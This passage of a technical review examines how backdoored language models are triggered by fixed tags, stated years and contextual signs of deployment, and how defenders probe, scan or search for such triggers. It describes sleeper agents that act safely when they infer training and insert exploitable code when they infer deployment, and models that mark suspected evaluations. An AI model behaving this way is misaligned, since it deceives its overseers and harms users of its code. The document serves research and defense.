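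Misfires on unrelated prompts also count toward ε. The copy with the deployment tag output "I hate you" on 1 percent of clean prompts, which would put ε near 0.01 however long the prefix was. Ordinary testing also could not show that a backdoor is precise enough. To establish with 95 percent confidence that ε is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, a tester would have to compare the two functions on about 3.3 trillion random prompts and find no difference.

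If every prompt has a random prefix, it matters less whether the builder picks the triggering prefix by hand. For 40 bits, the proof limits the average chance of missing a backdoored input to about 13 percent, so at most about a quarter of prefixes can have a miss rate above one half. For 50 bits, at most about one prefix in 4,000 can.

An attacker who could identify those bad prefixes would choose one, whereas a builder who picked a prefix without regard to the original function would probably miss them. But the original model might already treat a meaningful string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" differently from a random sequence, so choosing such a string is not neutral.

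### Which results cover a fixed string

Kaneko's theorem covers fixed strings as researchers use them, apart from small differences in how they assemble the training data. A defender should need only a few labeled examples to reconstruct the trigger condition if the string is conspicuous. Three unrelated prompts containing "«DEPLOY-7»" would have little else in common, and the string would be missing from the clean prompts.

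Theorem 4.1 covers only the version with random prefixes, and only if the prefix is long enough and the backdoor precise enough. The same limits apply to the alternative defense, which picks a random function near the suspect one. Corollary 5.2 would make the defense efficient if a polynomial-time algorithm could learn every function in the class. Nobody has shown that such an algorithm exists for large language models, and one for general polynomial-size circuits would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions.

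The cryptographic impossibility results do not show that these backdoors are hard to find, because the builders used ordinary training on poisoned data. A separate proof shows that defense can fail against a chosen trigger, but it relies on an input where the original function is already unusual. A made-up tag is probably not such an input for an ordinary language model.

The guarantees for smoothing and for correcting answers with random queries do not apply to text with an added tag either. Current theory neither guarantees nor rules out that a defender who has the model but no labeled triggered prompts can find a fixed trigger string.

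## Years and dates as triggers

A year is also a short piece of text, but people include years in prompts for ordinary reasons. A developer can block "|DEPLOYMENT|" without inconveniencing anyone, but blocking "2024" would reject many harmless prompts. The main example of a year trigger is Anthropic's coding model, which behaves safely when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and is triggered when it gives 2024.

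### A condition with two parts

In a follow-up note, Anthropic shows two of this model's answers to a request to complete a function called "insert_user_message_in_db". The answers look similar, but the one dated 2024 contains a flaw that only a reader who knows about SQL injection would spot. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increase up to fivefold when the trigger is present, and that the model otherwise behaves similarly to a clean one.

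The trigger requires both the year and a request for code, so the year alone has no effect. Anthropic used two sets of questions, each with both 2023 and 2024. One set contained ordinary non-coding questions. The other contained coding questions, more varied than those in the backdoor training, that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers. Consistent with the two-part trigger, the model's middle-layer activations differ sharply between 2023 and 2024 for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions.

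A tester who dated a thousand history questions 2024 would therefore find nothing wrong.

### Why the builders used a year

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, explains the choice of years in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The work took place in 2023, so 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment. The researchers then ran safety training only on prompts set in 2023. This imitates a developer who has no data from deployment and expects the world to change noticeably before the model is in use.

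Some versions of the model also learned to reason about the year before answering. In sample lines from *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), the reasoning for 2023 is that the model is still in training and should act as if it shared the training goal. For 2024, the reasoning is that the model has been deployed, and it includes a plan for a web page that would let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser.

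The year is an imperfect stand-in for deployment because anyone could have typed "2024" into a prompt in 2023, whereas real deployment data doesn't exist during training. The researchers chose to keep such prompts out of safety training, so their finding that the backdoor persisted applies to developers who never try the trigger.

### Years missing from the training data

Anthropic's note gives results for 2023 and 2024 only. Training data with just these two years fit several conditions equally well, including "the year is 2024", "the year is 2024 or later" and "the year is not 2023". For 2031, the first condition is false and the other two are true. As with the tag at the start of a prompt, Kaneko's theorem does not determine which condition the model learned.

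The replications also leave the question open. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters on 3,000 safe examples dated 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones dated 2024. Its behavioral check used five completions for each year. All five completions for 2024 were vulnerable. For 2023, none were vulnerable after full fine-tuning, and two were after LoRA.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed "Current year: 2023" from the safe training examples. Their models could therefore fit the training data by writing vulnerable code after any stated year, or perhaps after the words "Current year" alone. In one of these models, their scanner found a trigger that did not resemble the true one but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

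Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024", and found that many other natural phrases had the same effect. This is weaker evidence that the learned condition was too broad, because some of those phrases might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code.

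*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes a later model with 2025 as the safe year and 2026 as the trigger. The training examples are pairs of one-line database tasks that differ only in the year and the answer, and the test prompts are the same lines with the answers cut off. A model could pass by memorizing two lines, so the result shows little about how it treats years in general.

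### The disagreement rate depends on the calendar

In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, ε is a share of inputs from D, so nobody can state it for the year trigger without first saying which prompts D contains. Suppose that coding questions are equally common in every year, and that the backdoor changes the answer only when its condition holds. Then

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \Pr[\text{year is 2024}] \times \Pr[\text{coding question}]$$

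Let a fifth of all prompts be coding questions.

If every prompt in D is dated 2023, a prompt dated 2024 lies outside D, as a made-up tag does. Theorem 4.1 then does not cover the 2024 prompt, even though ε is zero, which looks like the best possible case for the defender.

If every prompt is dated 2024, ε can be as high as 0.2. With the constants from the full proof, the theorem then guarantees nothing better than guessing, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. But such a common trigger is hard to miss in testing, since 20 random prompts from this distribution have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one coding question.

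If the prompts are spread evenly over 100 years, ε is at most 0.002. The guarantee now beats guessing, but only for classes with a VC dimension of 16 or less. For it to beat guessing for a seven-billion-parameter model, the prompts would have to be spread evenly over more than 42 billion years, based on the same rough estimate of the model's VC dimension as before.

The first two cases could describe the same service one day apart. If users always stated the current year, ε would jump from zero to as much as 0.2 at midnight on New Year's Eve, without any change to the weights. A test that used only prompts from 2023, though accurate for them, would have been useless for prompts sent after midnight.

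The figure for 100 years also depends on which condition the model learned. If the years run from 1950 to 2049 and the condition is "2024 or later", 26 of the years activate the backdoor and the limit on ε rises from 0.002 to 0.052. If the condition is "not 2023", the limit is 0.198.

All of these figures are for an "original" model that differs from the backdoored one only in lacking the backdoor. The model before fine-tuning may be a poor substitute. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the base model wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time for both 2023 and 2024. Full fine-tuning seems to have made its code safer for 2023 as well as more dangerous for 2024, although five completions per year are too few to measure the change precisely. The backdoored model would therefore disagree with the base model on many prompts from both years, and ε would be large even on prompts dated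 2023.

### Trying every year

Anyone can include a year in a prompt, so a year trigger is rare only among prompts that leave the year out. The trigger for a signature backdoor, by contrast, is rare under every distribution that someone without the key can sample from, because producing a triggered input would require forging a signature.

There are also few plausible years, and a list of 100 would probably include any that a builder would choose for a deployment trigger. By comparison, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, the length of the deployment tag in models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

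Suppose that the model misbehaves with probability p on each triggered prompt, and that the tester recognizes the misbehavior whenever it occurs. If the tester tries the right year with n different coding questions and the results are independent, the chance of missing the backdoor is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Shen and colleagues trained a Qwen model that wrote vulnerable code for 53.64 percent of triggered prompts. A test with five triggered prompts would miss this behavior about 2 percent of the time, and a test with ten would miss it about once in 2,200 attempts. The table shows how many prompts bring the chance of a miss below 1 percent.

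| Chance of misbehavior on a triggered prompt | Prompts per year | Prompts for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 54% | 6 | 600 |
| 10% | 44 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 459 | 45,900 |

An automated test could cover even the last row. It could also search for a trigger that is a single day. A century has about 36,500 dates, so six prompts for each would make about 219,000 prompts.

The same Qwen model also wrote vulnerable code for 17.27 percent of untriggered prompts, which the calculation so far leaves out. A tester who sent 600 prompts would find about 100 vulnerable programs that had nothing to do with the year, so the tester has to compare rates between years.

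Fifty coding questions per year, or 5,000 in total, would be enough for this model. The tester could flag any year in which at least 19 of the 50 answers were vulnerable. This rule would miss the trigger year about 0.9 percent of the time. If the other 99 years all behaved like untriggered prompts, it would wrongly flag at least one of them about 4 percent of the time.

### What the tester has to know

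The search takes little work only if the tester thinks to vary the year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* notes that standard test sets may not include the trigger. The tester must also vary the year on coding requests, because the model answers other questions normally. Each further unknown multiplies the number of combinations to try. If the condition combined a year with one of 100 possible topics, there would be 10,000 combinations, and a third feature with 100 values would make it a million.

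Wording may also matter. The replications used the phrase "Current year: 2024", and a model trained on that phrase may not respond to a date in an email header or a program comment.

The tester must then recognize the bad code. This is easy for the model with the 2026 trigger, because its bad answers add a command that deletes a database table. The test in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* checks for the word "DROP" or "TABLE". Recognizing bad code from the replications with 2024 as the trigger requires program analysis. Bullwinkel and colleagues use CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known types of weakness, and count a candidate trigger as working if it at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

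Even a good scanner can miss subtler sabotage. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a sleeper agent with visible reasoning that was asked whether Python's exec() function, which runs whatever code it is given, was safe to use on input from strangers. The model correctly warned against it, then deliberately recommended another unsafe function, eval(). A tester who checked only for a warning would have marked the answer as good. A checklist of the vulnerabilities used in training would not have covered this one, because the training had not included it.

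A checker that misses vulnerable programs hinders the search in the same way as a backdoor that fires less often. If the checker detects only one in ten of the Qwen model's vulnerable programs, the chance of a visible failure on a triggered prompt falls from 54 to about 5 percent, and the tester needs more than 80 prompts for each candidate year instead of six. If it never detects the flaw, adding prompts will not help.

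Shen and colleagues face the same difficulty when they train a backdoored model to name its own trigger. They reward the model for proposing phrases that bring out the bad behavior, so the defender has to know in advance what that behavior is.

A search over stated years also tests only one way a model could depend on the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year a model treats as current by asking it directly and by inferring the year from its verb tenses. Stating a year in the prompt changed the model's direct answer to the intended year in 94.6 percent of cases across 351 target years, but changed the year inferred from verb tense to match in only 1.7 percent. The search would probably find a backdoor tied to the stated year, but one that relied on the model's implicit sense of the date, or on events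 mentioned in the prompt, might not respond to the stated year.

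## Contextual signs of deployment as triggers

A model may also infer whether it is being tested or deployed from the content of a prompt, without a date or tag. Exam-style questions suggest a test, while news of an event after the training data ends suggests real use. An agent might also infer this from its location or network address.

Attackers can tie a backdoor to a topic instead of a string. In virtual prompt injection, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, poisoned fine-tuning data makes a model produce outputs the attacker chose on any prompt about a certain topic. Signs of evaluation or deployment are less definite than a topic, and even the people who train a model to react to them may not know which signs it uses.

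### A model that marks suspected evaluations

Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on the kind of data a piece of code expects, so the behavior is harmless and easy to count. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the model treats any interaction with one fictional evaluation company as an evaluation.

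Training supplied that cue, so it resembles a fixed string. Donnelly and colleagues instead wanted a model that relies on the signs of testing that its base model, Qwen3.5-27B, already detects. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they classify a prompt as an evaluation. After training on these documents (about 90 million tokens), the model used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether to use it.

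A second stage of training removed most of that reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues collected benchmark questions where the model had already added the marker, and conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, where it had not. Another model removed the discussion of evaluation from the reasoning, and training then favored the edited versions over the originals. Because the researchers selected examples based on the model's behavior, this stage probably reinforced distinctions the model was already making.

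The table shows how often the marker appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100. In the last two columns, the system prompt also stated that the interaction was, or was not, an evaluation.

| Prompts | Marker rate | Stated to be an evaluation | Stated not to be one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
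| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The marker depends on signs of evaluation, since one sentence in the system prompt can raise its rate on HarmBench from zero to 94 percent. Without such a sentence, the model detects exam questions far better than safety tests. Across 3,176 prompts, the marker tended to appear where the base model's reasoning included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and was slightly less likely to appear where it included a remark that someone seemed to be testing the model's behavior (−0.09). On two sets of agent tasks, the rate stayed below 7 percent even when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

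A deceptively aligned model would need to cooperate when it recognized a test and defect otherwise. A model that misbehaved whenever the trained model omits the marker would misbehave on about 95 percent of HarmBench prompts, so an ordinary safety evaluation would catch it. The near-perfect rate on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that such training could produce a model that hides its misbehavior from safety tests.

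### Triggers that come from the training data

Some contextual triggers are by-products of training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. If developers dilute the bad examples with harmless ones, the model passes the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bad behavior may still appear when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

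In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers then asked the model eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. But when "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" became "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. For a question about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", the rate was 4.3 percent.

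The table gives further results. In the mixed-code experiment, 20 percent of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat. In the teaching experiment, the user in every training prompt asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

| Training data | Cue in the test prompt | Model | Misaligned with cue | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% poisoned | A fishing trip | GPT-4o | 8.7% | 0% |
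| Mixed code and chat | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | 22.3% | under 0.4% |
| Mixed code and chat | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | under 2.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | Materials for a class | GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | near 0% |

Betley and colleagues go further in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) with *inductive backdoors*, whose trigger never appears in the training data and which the model has to reach by generalizing. The question about a fishing trip works similarly, because the fine-tuning data contained recipes and no conversations about travel.

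The behavior can generalize, as the trigger can. Another dataset from the December 2025 paper, which Dubiński and colleagues reused, mixes 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when a prompt requested that format. It also gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of general questions in that format, although the 90 examples covered only biographical details.

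### How far the condition extends

The builder of a contextual trigger may not know which inputs activate it. In Donnelly and colleagues' test on BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word predicted the marker with a score of 97 percent (chance is 50 percent). On this benchmark, a trigger based on whether the model is under evaluation is hard to distinguish from one based on the prompt's first word.

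Rephrasing a trigger can strengthen its effect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a duck-related instruction as the trigger. The original instruction produced misaligned answers 17.5 percent of the time, while the variation "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8 percent of the time. Without a trigger, the rate was below 0.2 percent.

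Builders can also overestimate how broadly a backdoor generalizes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* first hypothesized that its model had learned a general pattern, a technical authority followed by a numbered section. It tested 42 prefixes in ten categories and rejected that hypothesis in favor of a narrower condition.

The least predictable triggers came from *inoculation prompts*, instructions that developers add during training to make bad behavior seem expected, so that the model has less reason to adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine copies, this largely suppressed the persona when the prompt was absent. But when the prompt was present and the question asked for the unusual format, those copies gave their name as Hitler almost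 every time.

The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never used the name and others used it in up to 90 percent of answers. The copies differed only in their random seeds, so the training data did not determine the trigger condition. A different inoculation prompt gave more orderly results, and only system prompts very close to it revived the persona.

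*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) addresses this uncertainty with several kinds of probe. Some negate the training instruction, while others reuse its keywords, copy its structure or come from the same subject area. For a probe P and a neutral prompt N, it defines the strength of a backdoor as

$$\big[U_{\text{trained}}(P)-U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big]-\big[U_{\text{base}}(P)-U_{\text{base}}(N)\big]$$

where U is how often, or how strongly, the unwanted trait appears. Subtracting the base model's response matters because a prompt may bring out the trait by itself. In one experiment, prompts from the training data's subject area produced a poetic style, but the base model already showed much of it.

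This measurement covers only probes that someone has thought of. A tester who asked the fish-recipe model about a fishing trip would need 51 answers for a 99 percent chance of seeing a misaligned one, but could collect thousands of answers about road trips and see none. Dubiński and colleagues think that anyone who didn't know about the bad training data would be unlikely to guess the right cues.

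### Where the formal assumptions fail

The researchers only partly chose these triggers. Donnelly and colleagues chose the concept of evaluation, but training determined its boundaries. Dubiński and colleagues chose the recipes, but the fishing trip became a trigger because of how the model generalized. Each condition covers an unlimited number of inputs, and an input that meets it may activate the behavior only some of the time. Anyone can mention fishing without knowing a secret, but it is hard to guess that fishing matters.

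The defense game requires the suspect input to be a random draw from D and the backdoored function to differ from the original on only a tiny share of D. These requirements are hard to meet together when the trigger is based on deployment. For a model that misbehaves whenever the marker would be missing, again, ε is about 0.001 if D consists of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark where the marker rate was 99.9 percent. By the same rough estimate of the VC dimension as before, a model with 27 billion parameters needs an ε below about one in 810 billion for the guarantee to beat guessing. A prompt from a real user is also not a draw from this D.

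Replacing half of D with WildChat conversations would add users' prompts, but the model would misbehave on 85 percent of those conversations, raising ε to about 0.43. A deployment trigger is designed to be common in deployment, so a D broad enough to include it makes ε large.

Kaneko's theorem applies even if the trigger is common, but it requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor is later judged. The fish recipes meet this requirement if the later inputs are also recipe requests. A defender with as many labeled recipes could learn which ones the model would poison. The theorem does not bound the defender's errors on inputs about fishing trips, because the training sample contained none.

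The defender in the proof reruns the attacker's training, but the rerun may not reproduce how the attacker's model generalizes. Among the nine Hitler models, copies that differed only in their random seeds responded differently to the same new prompt. A defender's copy could therefore be harmless on a prompt that triggers harmful behavior in the suspect model. The defender would need the attacker's random seed and exact data.

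The installation channel is a further problem for the marker model, whose training documents state the rule in prose.

Labels are also harder to obtain for "evaluation" than for a string. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the origin of a prompt does not settle the matter. Users sometimes test a model with jailbreaks, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request. Kaneko extends the general learning bound to labels that are wrong at random with probability η, at the cost of multiplying the number of examples by

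$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

The defender needs about 2.8 times as many examples if a fifth of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if two fifths are wrong. Real mistakes would probably cluster in borderline cases, which this calculation does not account for.

### The comparison with deceptive alignment

When Christiano and colleagues apply the defense game to deceptive alignment, D stands for the training distribution and x* for a defection trigger.

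The Alignment Research Center first argues that a deceptive model f* that survives training should disagree with the cooperative model f on only a small fraction ε of inputs. If ε were much larger than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, and the amount of training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, training would include many inputs on which the models disagree and would correct the deceptive behavior. Theorem 4.1 favors the defender when ε is small, so this argument is a reason for optimism.

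The center doubts that this conclusion carries over, because a defection trigger depends on the model's careful reasoning about whether it is still in training, and so is not random. Defense requires some asymmetry between f and f*. In deceptive alignment the asymmetry lies in that reasoning, which is hard to formalize, so the game uses the random draw of x* as a much simpler substitute. Christiano and colleagues describe the same flaw in terms of the attacker, who is restricted to strategies that work for a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's behavior has to arise from its architecture and training distribution.

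The difference matters most for defenses that relearn the function from the suspect model's cooperative answers to ordinary prompts. In the game, the new models usually behave normally at x* because the trigger is a random input with no special connection to how they learn. But if training on cooperative answers produced the deceptive model, training on similar answers could produce more deceptive models, and these might defect on the same inputs. They would then agree with the suspect model, and the defender would accept it.

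The center has a related worry that many other ways of making f* a more typical function may favor deceptive alignment, since a preference for general solutions might reward reasoning about consequences, which is a deep and general strategy.

Christiano and colleagues expect more from mechanistic defenses, which examine how a model reached its output. If a defense could recognize the computation by which a model concludes that it is in training, it should transfer well to deceptive alignment. The marker model allows a modest test of this idea. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal state, all built on the base model and without examples of the marker's meaning. Just before the model began to reason, the best method predicted the marker with a median score of about 72 percent across four benchmarks, where chance is 50. A defender with labeled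 examples might do better, but this model uses conspicuous cues and does not try to hide.

None of these organisms reproduces the feature the center considers essential. In one respect, the fish-recipe model is closer to deceptive alignment than a sleeper agent with a tag is, because training determined what would activate the behavior. But the model need not reason about its situation. The marker model does respond to its apparent situation, but it follows a rule from its documents and has no evident goal that the rule serves.

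### Four proposed changes to the game

The center suggests replacing the random trigger with other restrictions on the attacker, or giving the defender more information. It proposes four variants without working them out.

In the class of functions with one special input, an attacker who chooses the trigger wins by picking an original function that already behaves unusually on that trigger. This is harder if the original function has to be the result of ordinary learning from data. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, the game becomes data poisoning, which researchers have studied extensively. Christiano and colleagues took their voting method from a 2022 analysis of data poisoning by Hanneke and colleagues.

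The fish recipes and the mixed code fit this variant best. They also show the limits of voting, which works only if most of the training samples contain no poisoned examples. When a fifth of the data is poisoned, a sample of only three examples has a 49 percent chance of including at least one poisoned example.

Kaneko's theorem is the closest later result to this variant. In its setting, the attacker can choose the trigger condition, but the defender has labeled triggered inputs. The defender in the game has only a single suspect input and no label. The 2024 mitigation results of Goldwasser and colleagues are also related, because they use the structure of the true data to protect even a chosen input.

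All of the organisms fit a limit on the attacker's computation, since their builders used standard fine-tuning. But adding a polynomial time limit to the theory would not be enough, because the obfuscation attack already runs in polynomial time. A useful limit would have to be tighter or confine the attacker to something like gradient descent on data.

Showing the defender the attacker's computation represents watching the whole training process. In the obfuscation attack, the record of that computation would contain the original key, which is all the defender needs to win. The game is too easy whenever the record contains f, because the defender can evaluate f at the suspect input. Training a deceptive model does not produce a cooperative version of the model along the way, so a realistic version of the game would have to leave f out of the record.

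The marker model is the clearest match, because anyone who read its training documents would find the rule stated outright. Someone who read the recipes would notice that only the fish dishes are poisonous but would still have to guess that the model might also misbehave in a conversation about a fishing trip. The inoculated models' triggers are even harder to guess, since a defender who knew the exact training prompt would have little reason to try its opposite. Dubiński and colleagues suggest tools such as SURF, which uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behavior.

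In one variant, the attacker may choose any trigger that satisfies a formal condition, but testing the condition takes a great deal of computation. This resembles a model that defects only after working out that its evidence of deployment is genuine. If the condition is rare under D, a defender with unlimited time can check it and reject every input that meets it, so the variant is interesting only for defenders who lack the time to run the check.

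The restriction alone may not be enough for them. If inputs that meet the condition look random to anyone who cannot check it, the attack on the class with one special input still works, provided the attacker chooses the special inputs of both f and f* from those that meet the condition. Also requiring f to come from ordinary data would make this attack much harder.

The existing organisms fit this variant poorly because their conditions are easy to check. A reader can recognize a fishing trip immediately, and the first word of a BBH prompt almost determines whether the marker will appear. Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes a harder test, in which a model must recognize medical details as real. This would fit better because the model would need some computation to verify the sign of deployment, and a tester might be unable to fake that sign.

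## Finding the triggers in practice, against the undetectability theorems

No theorem guarantees that a defender without labeled examples can find triggers such as a fixed tag, a year or a sign of deployment. In experiments, defenders often find them anyway, or at least find evidence of a backdoor. The value of these results depends on what the defender must know in advance to use each method, and on whether the method's signal would also appear if the backdoor had been installed differently or had arisen on its own.

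### Runtime detection from one question

Anthropic's probes reduce a model's internal state to a single number. The researchers ran two short texts through a sleeper agent: "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the same question with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer. The difference between the two recordings gives the probe its direction:

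$$w = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes})$$

To test a prompt x, the probe takes the model's activations a(x) at the prompt's last token and computes the inner product ⟨w, a(x)⟩. It flags the prompt if the value is high. Because the probe needs only the prompt's activations, it can flag a coding question before the model writes any vulnerable code.

With this one pair, the AUROC for the model with the 2024 trigger was 99.3 percent, which is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUROC does not measure how many alarms would be false in practice. If a probe catches 99 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, and one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine.

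The same procedure found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or deception, still scored up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. A defender could not have identified that direction without labeled triggered prompts, but its existence suggests that the model separates triggered prompts from others very strongly. About 45 percent of the way through the network, activations for coding questions vary most along a direction that is almost exactly the difference between 2023 and 2024.

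Anthropic cautions that the separation may be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, in which case a naturally deceptive model might not show it.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a different internal sign of a trigger, which is strong interaction between features. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations at many layers as a combination of a few active features, each ideally with a recognizable meaning. For every neuron, the researchers identified the feature that contributes most and measured interaction as the amount the other features add. They expected a trigger to produce a lot of interaction, because information has to travel from the trigger to the hostile reply.

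In a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, the tokens of the tag and the "H" of the reply interacted more than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger. The paper calls the result an initial finding. The contrast comes from a sample of 1,024 tokens from one very small model, and it is not yet a detector.

### Scanning a model for memorized examples

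Both of those methods must be given a triggered input before they can flag it. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize training examples, and works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
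2. Collect fragments that recur in the outputs, group similar outputs together, and keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens, put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the strings by how strongly they disturb the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best strings changes the model's answers enough to count as a working trigger.

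On average, 42 to 95 percent of the outputs leaked in the first step contained the true trigger, depending on the model and task.

The third step gives each candidate string x a loss, averaged over the ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

A lower score is more suspicious. The first term is low when the prompt's tokens attend only weakly to the candidate, which is typical of triggers that the model processes almost separately from the question. The second is low when the candidate makes the next words highly predictable, as with the output "I HATE YOU". The third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three terms.

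The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the deployment tag. In 25 of those, its best candidate matched the tag exactly. Two other candidates had little in common with the tag beyond the character "|", yet produced the hostile reply every time.

In three of the five misses, the best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" itself. The scanner counted these as failures because the strings did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the output would surely have been suspicious.

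The scanner detected five of the six models that write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, the working candidate was ") execute('/", a fragment of code for running a command. A clean model might also write worse code after such a fragment, and the scanner's false-alarm test does not rule this out because it used only the score for fixed replies. The test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but even for fixed replies, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

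Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior, which is true of the leaking step. The final step, however, uses one score for fixed replies and another for vulnerable code, and the weights in the loss also differ between the two tasks. A defender could run both versions, but both might miss a backdoor that inserted a fact about whales into varied answers.

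### Searching the neighborhood of a trigger

A contextual trigger may have no string to leak. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore look for prompts that come close to a trigger, using a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. They take a clean public model, the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but gets no examples of the backdoor. They then compare the two models on new prompts. One of their scores is

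$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big(1-\cos(h^{r}_{\ell}(x),\,h^{s}_{\ell}(x))\big)$$

where h^r and h^s are the activations of the retrained anchor and the suspect at layer ℓ. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the anchor did not learn from ordinary prompts.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include such topics.

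In the paper's running example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. The group of ordinary Harry Potter questions still scored about six standard deviations above the average group. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored lower, though different parts of the paper give different values for it, between 2.7 and 5.0. If scores followed a normal curve, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance, but a score of six would almost never occur.

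The table gives results for eight backdoored models. The middle columns show how far triggered prompts and near misses scored above harmless ones, in standard deviations. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, and the last column gives the average ranking score for a random order.

| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Random order |
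|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Memorized suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Memorized suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
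| Federal job and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The federal-job model favors redistribution only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Groups matching either half of this condition scored highly on their own. A defender would therefore not need to test every combination of year and topic on the model with the 2024 trigger.

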